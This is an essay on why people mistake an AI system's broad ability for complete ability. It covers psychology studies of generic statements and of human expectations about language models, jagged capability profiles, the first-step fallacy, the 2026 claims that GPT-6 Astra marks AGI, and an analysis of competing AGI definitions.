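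People in one study agreed about half the time with sentences such as "all ducks lay eggs". In *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011) later found that people often agree despite knowing that only females lay eggs, and even after saying moments earlier that male ducks don't. They call this the generic overgeneralisation effect. They propose that people judge the easier sentence, "ducks lay eggs", and give the same answer for the harder one. Three-year-olds make a similar mistake, answering "do all shoes have laces?" as if the question were "do shoes have laces?" Leslie and colleagues also tested whether adults take "all ducks" to mean only the ducks that could lay eggs, as some linguists suspect, and found that this did not explain the effect.

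Listeners can also take a generic to claim more than the speaker's evidence supports. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), in *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications*, used invented animals called lorches. People accepted "lorches have purple feathers" as true even when only 10% or 30% of lorches had them, but people who were given the sentence without a percentage took it to mean that nearly all lorches did. An engineer who has watched a model fix 30% of the bugs in a program could honestly say that it fixes bugs, and a manager could take this to mean that it fixes nearly all of them.

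Cimpian and colleagues also found that people accept generics more readily when the property is dangerous or distinctive. In *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) confirmed the effect of danger in three further experiments but think earlier work may have overestimated its size.

Scientists are also influenced by generics. *Generics in science communication* compared how laypeople, experts and language models interpret scientific conclusions. Overall, the three groups interpreted generic claims as applying more widely than claims in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". They also rated past-tense claims as more credible. A company that wrote "the model solved 12 of 40 problems" instead of "the model solves problems" might therefore be more accurate and more convincing.

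None of these experiments tested sentences like "the model can reason", which is about one system rather than a kind of animal. But the word "can" probably makes it even easier to mistake broad ability for complete ability. In one ordinary sense, a model can reason if it has reasoned correctly once, so the sentence leaves out how many problems the model can handle and how often it succeeds at each.

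The names of tests and programs have a similar effect. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that programmers were naming parts of their code "UNDERSTAND" and then believing the label. He suggested calling such code "G0034" until they had shown that it understood anything. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) extends this complaint to benchmarks. After systems beat the human scores on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset, headlines announced that computers were becoming better than humans at reading. But the tests covered only limited versions of reading, and systems could often find the right answer from statistical cues in the wording.

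### What one success leads people to expect

Someone who can answer university physics questions can almost certainly do school arithmetic, but may or may not know much about Japanese literature. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people infer one ability from another in language models. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, and did not name any particular model.

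For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates at all. This is evidence against the simplest explanation of the mistake, that any success makes people expect success everywhere. People revised when two questions seemed related, and did so consistently enough that BERT, a small language model, could predict which pairs would lead to a revision with an AUROC of 0.81.

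Models don't fail where people expect. Llama-2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly and then got a line of basic arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of footballers swapping positions in one problem but failed on an almost identical one. In both cases, people who had seen the first answer became more confident about the second.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's beliefs, as predicted by BERT, matched the models' answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 came first, with 0.569 out of 1. When mistakes counted so heavily that a user would need to be 99% sure of an answer before relying on it, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379. They conclude that larger models can induce false confidence.

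GPT-4 came last, but even the best of the eight models, the much smaller Alpaca, scored only 0.392. At this setting, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be in the model on questions it gets wrong. The scores imply that this confidence would average a little over 60% for every model. People would have trusted all eight far too much, and GPT-4 only slightly more than the others.

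A broader model can still do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly gives the first model only arithmetic, but assumes the second can do all three and gives it all of them. With 100 questions of each kind, the first model gets 100 right and none wrong, while the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The second is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good.

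Other studies suggest that people judge how hard a task will be for an AI system by how hard they would find it themselves. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predict other people's choices much better than an AI system's. It also cites Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that people project human ideas of difficulty onto language models. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against this. Expertise may not help much. *Position* (2024), which urges researchers to stop making unscientific claims about AGI, argues that specialists also feel pressure to interpret opaque systems in human terms.

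This evidence could be out of date if people have since got used to language models. A newer study, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), had 240 people use one simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, with a fixed accuracy for each task. When someone's estimate of the assistant's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was three to four points higher. People also learned slowly, typically lowering an estimate from 80% to about 70% when the results should have lowered it to 60%.

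Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because scores on different benchmarks rise together. A good grammar checker is therefore more likely than a bad one to be good at planning trips, and carrying over three or four points in ten may be sensible for real models. The slow learning is harder to defend, because by then people have direct evidence about the task.

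### Jagged profiles

These expectations cause trouble because the strengths and weaknesses of many AI systems are distributed differently from people's. Such systems have a jagged profile, in which they are strong at some tasks and weak at others that people expect to go with them.

The best-known evidence is a 2023 field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants realistic work, some with GPT-4 and some without. On 18 tasks within the model's range, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. On another task, which the researchers chose because it lay outside that range, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. The two kinds of task looked similar, so the consultants had little warning of which they were doing. The experiment shows that misplaced trust can do serious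 harm, but with only one task outside the range, it can't show how often this happens in ordinary consulting. Nobody seems to have repeated it with current models.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes such failures as local and opaque. A model may answer one request well and a nearly identical one badly, and the user often can't tell beforehand which will happen. High average performance is therefore of limited help, because a user who doesn't know where the errors are has to check every answer or accept some errors.

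Tests of more recent models still find uneven abilities. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) examined nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Models that were excellent at recognising emotions often failed to be consistently empathetic in conversation. People would expect those two abilities to go together, since someone who notices that a friend is upset usually knows roughly how to respond. Like Dell'Acqua's experiment, this study tested models that companies have since replaced.

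The gaps may at least be predictable. The systems in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* had similar profiles, so someone who knows where one system fails may have a reasonable idea of where to check another.

People's abilities are also uneven, but in familiar ways. Nobody is surprised that a brilliant mathematician needs a calculator to multiply eight-digit numbers. Mitchell points out that people underestimate what they do effortlessly, such as recognising a face or walking down a crowded pavement, because they are unaware of the work involved. They therefore tend to assume that a machine that can do something people find difficult, such as playing Go, can easily do the rest. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that the computers of his day could instead reach adult scores on intelligence tests but lacked the perception and mobility of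 a one-year-old.

### The first-step fallacy

Some people accept that a system can't do everything yet but treat its successes as proof that it soon will. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. He objected to the belief that every improvement in a program, however trivial, is progress along a single path to full intelligence. His brother Stuart compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon.

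Mitchell gives several examples. Admirers of Deep Blue called it the first step of an AI revolution, IBM described its quiz-playing program Watson as a first step into a new era of computing, and some saw GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence. Earlier, in 1960, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Mitchell and Dreyfus both think the obstacle to general intelligence is common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing.

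Machines have since done several things that sceptics considered very hard for them. In 2021 Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and chatbots now do it routinely. She opened her paper with failed predictions about self-driving cars, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, and Waymo, which runs many of them, publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers. Mitchell had claimed only that these things were harder than people thought, not that they were impossible. Still, this progress is a good reason not to treat the current list of failures as permanent.

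Dreyfus's argument also fits language models less well than it fits the programs he criticised. Improving Deep Blue made it better only at chess, whereas a new language model is usually better than its predecessor at many kinds of task, including some its developers had not specifically worked on. Talk of progress towards greater breadth therefore makes more sense than it used to.

This progress doesn't show that the remaining tasks will be automated at the same pace. Developers tend to start with tasks that are easy for machines, easy to score or profitable, so the remaining ones are probably harder. If a firm has automated 90 of its 100 tasks in nine years, at ten a year, it would be unwise to expect the last ten to take only one more year, because they may include the task that no system has yet been able to do.

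### The declarations about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said that, in his view, "we're there". He also suggested that people might later see this as the period when AGI was created, possibly with Astra. On 6 September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips trained the model, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society noted four days later that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

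According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The complaint about definitions is fair, but the one about evidence is harder to defend, because there was plenty of evidence about what Astra could do. The AGI Society collected OpenAI's results, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Astra also scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

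These scores count as passes or failures only once someone sets a bar. Adding Astra's standard result of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 makes seven scores. Astra passes six of the tests if the bar is 50%, three if it is 60%, and one if it is 75%. Someone who wanted to call Astra general, or to deny that it is, could pick a suitable bar after seeing the results.

Astra has no results on other proposed tests. The AGI Society lists only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and for the Lovelace test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain. It adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed components of general intelligence. A missing result is not a failure, but a reader who sees a long list of high scores can easily forget the tests that nobody has run, especially as companies choose which results to announce.

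People can also easily credit one system with another's achievements. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids move. The AGI Society pointed out that a different, more capable internal model had produced the proof, and that Astra had only formalised and checked it. The proof still needed independent scrutiny, and it was evidence of what OpenAI could build rather than of Astra's abilities.

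People can mistake broad ability for complete ability by crediting a single AI system with what many systems can do together. Suppose ten systems each do a different tenth of a firm's tasks. It would be true that AI can do all the firm's work, but no single system could do more than a tenth of it. News coverage encourages the mistake by using "AI" for a program that predicts how proteins fold, another that drives a taxi and a third that writes essays.

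The AGI Society's own use of evidence from earlier GPT models carries the same risk, to a lesser degree. The evidence is relevant because a newer model usually does at least as well as its predecessor, but there are exceptions, such as the puzzle game on which Claude Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8.

Experts quoted in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* objected mainly that the claim went too far beyond the evidence. Johnson said that people had moved far too quickly from results on particular tests to talk of an AGI era. Walsh thought that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is "general". He is right about a single short test. A large random sample of tasks could still settle a claim about a defined class of tasks, but Brockman and Huang did not name one.

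### The case that AGI has already arrived

Others have argued in detail for the same conclusion. Those who argue it best distinguish "many" from "all", but think "all" was never the right requirement.

In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University published an essay arguing that AGI was already here. They compared that year's language models with ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945 that was slow, unreliable and hard to program. People now recognise ENIAC as general-purpose, and later computers improved on it without adding generality. The two writers likewise expected later models to be much better than those of 2023, but thought the step from narrow to general had already happened. Their main evidence was that the models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

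After Astra's release, Agüera y Arcas restated the argument in an interview with Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He says that a chess program and a language model are each trained on one task, but that predicting the next word of a text is special because it requires knowledge of whatever the text is about. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can go on to do an open-ended range of other things. Models can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly. On this view, the first language models were general but not very good.

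The term "AGI-complete" seems to be modelled on one from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if one can convert every other problem in the class into it. Many tasks can be converted into predicting text. For example, a perfect predictor of what a good lawyer would write next could summarise a contract if given its text followed by "In summary". But a perfect predictor would also have to correctly complete the sentence "The prime factors of this 600-digit number are", which no existing system can do in a reasonable time. Complete mastery of language would therefore bring enormous breadth, but real models, which have mastered grammar and a great deal else, can still give the wrong factors.

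There is still some evidence that language matters. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that language models are the only AI systems that show strong reasoning across many subjects, and that no system without language reasons well about causes, people's intentions and basic physics. This fits Agüera y Arcas's view, but training data offers another explanation. Language models learn from text about nearly everything, whereas most other systems learn from something specific, such as chess games or protein structures. The breadth could come from the range of the data rather than from language. *Language and Thought* also accepts that language and reasoning could occur separately, and imagines a system that speaks fluent English but can answer almost no question correctly. Musser notes that some people who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do mathematics,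 play chess and compose music.

Early language models often failed at easy tasks, such as counting letters, while succeeding at much harder ones. This is another weakness in the claim that they were general at a low level, because there was no level of difficulty below which one could rely on them. They did a very wide range of things, though, and that may be all that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig need for their argument.

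Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks pointed out in *Nature* in 2026 that no human is completely general. Every person fails at most of the things that people can do. Nobody speaks all the world's languages or has mastered every science, for example, yet we still call people generally intelligent. Requiring a machine to do everything would therefore hold it to a standard that no human has met.

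General intelligence doesn't seem to require complete ability, so finding something a system can't do isn't enough to refute the claim that it is AGI. People have gaps too, though they can fill many of them. Someone who doesn't speak Mandarin could learn it, whereas a language model that can't store new memories has to wait for its developers to add that ability. This difference doesn't save the objection, because some human gaps are permanent. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, yet he still scored above average on intelligence tests, and few people would say that he had stopped being generally intelligent.

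The argument doesn't establish that current systems have as much breadth as a person. A definition that drops "all" needs another standard, and "as wide a range as a typical human" still depends on which tasks count and how much. Molaison's gap hardly affected his test scores, but it left him unable to live alone. An employer choosing a system for months of connected work would want to know about such a gap, whether or not the system counted as general.

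Others reply that the models have the wrong kind of ability. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet or use vast computing power for simple questions. This objection concerns resource use and would apply to a system of any breadth. Ben Goertzel said that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. His comparison is an odd reason to deny that Astra is general, because a system that could do everything he can do would be general by most people's standards. He may mean that Astra does only some of those things.

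### When one failure is taken as proof

The opposite mistake is to treat a single gap as proof that a system is narrow. People may make it for the same reasons that they overestimate systems. In Vafa and colleagues' model of people's judgements, someone had on average a 46% chance of revising an estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Biswas and colleagues cite a study in which a bad experience with one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

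The mistake also appears in arguments about benchmarks. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a 2025 discussion, argued that solving the benchmark's puzzles would not make a system AGI but that failing to solve them showed it wasn't. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* also argues that even a score of 100% would not prove that a system is AGI, and cites the nearly flat results of successive GPT models on the same test. However, GPT-5.6 Sol later solved most of the test's puzzles.

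One can consistently treat a test as necessary but not sufficient, as a driving school does with the written exam. But if every new test is treated this way, so that passing never counts in a system's favour and any failure disqualifies it, then the system has to pass every test that anyone might think of, and the requirement becomes "all" again. Forrester complains that critics of AGI claims keep moving the goalposts in this way, towards abilities that look more like superintelligence.

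One failure can show little about a model's other abilities, as an example from the discussion of o3 illustrates. A participant had played hangman with another OpenAI model, o4-mini, which had to think of a word. It rejected the letter B, then revealed that the word was "butterfly". Someone else had just played the game with no trouble, apparently because the model was doing the guessing. When the model had to choose the word, it may never have settled on one, since it had no private place to write it down between turns. This weakness would matter in any task that involves keeping a secret over a long conversation, but it is hardly evidence about whether the model can summarise a contract.

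A gap in an AI system's abilities matters more when it affects many other tasks. A system that couldn't store new memories would do badly at a large share of office jobs, but very few would be affected if it couldn't play hangman.

### One claim under six kinds of definition

The claim that Aguilera Briones tested, that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, moves directly from "many" to AGI. He wrote it himself to represent a common argument and does not attribute it to anyone in particular. He then applied five kinds of definition to it, along with the "deflationary" view that no single definition of AGI is available or even desirable. He also graded the definitions themselves as high, partial or low on five criteria:

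- whether one can turn the definition into a test
- whether it requires breadth
- whether it is clear about autonomy
- whether it specifies whom or what to compare the system with
- whether its meaning stays the same over time

| Kind of definition | What it counts | Verdict on the claim | "High" grades out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Results on chosen tasks | Can pass | 0 |
| Economic | Human labour replaced | Undetermined | 0 |
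| DeepMind's levels | Place on a grid of level and breadth | "Emerging", so not yet | 2 |
| Psychometric | Full profile of human abilities | Fails | 3 |
| Skill acquisition | Efficiency at learning new tasks | Fails | 3 |
| Deflationary | Nothing | Declines to judge | Not comparable |

Even under a performance definition, the claim holds only if one accepts that the chosen tasks are broad enough. Aguilera Briones thinks it sounds stronger than it is because it mentions a well-educated adult. The claim covers only the chosen tasks, but the phrase suggests a comparison with everything such a person can do.

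The grades are less independent of the verdicts than they look. A definition that accepts any set of tasks the claimant likes gets a low grade for breadth, and the claim can pass under it for the same reason. A performance definition that fixed a wide range of tasks beforehand and stated exactly which adults to compare with would earn better grades and make the claim harder to establish. The grades measure how well a definition would settle public disputes, and Aguilera Briones doesn't present them as a measure of which definition is true.

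Working alone, he chose the definitions, graded them and applied them to the claim. He also checked whether his conclusion held under a different grouping of the definitions, but he devised that grouping too. He acknowledges that independent graders have not yet tried the method, so another person might assign different grades, particularly where he chose "partial".

He considers the objection that the stricter definitions set the bar too high. He replies that this disputes which definition should have authority, but doesn't show that the claim holds under all of them. Supporters of the claim may no longer need the objection when general intelligence is defined by skill acquisition. The verdict under that definition relied on a 2025 competition entry, and commercial models have since solved most puzzles of the kind it failed, though with far more computing power. The verdict under the psychometric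 definition relied on GPT-5's scores, so updating it would require testing a current model.
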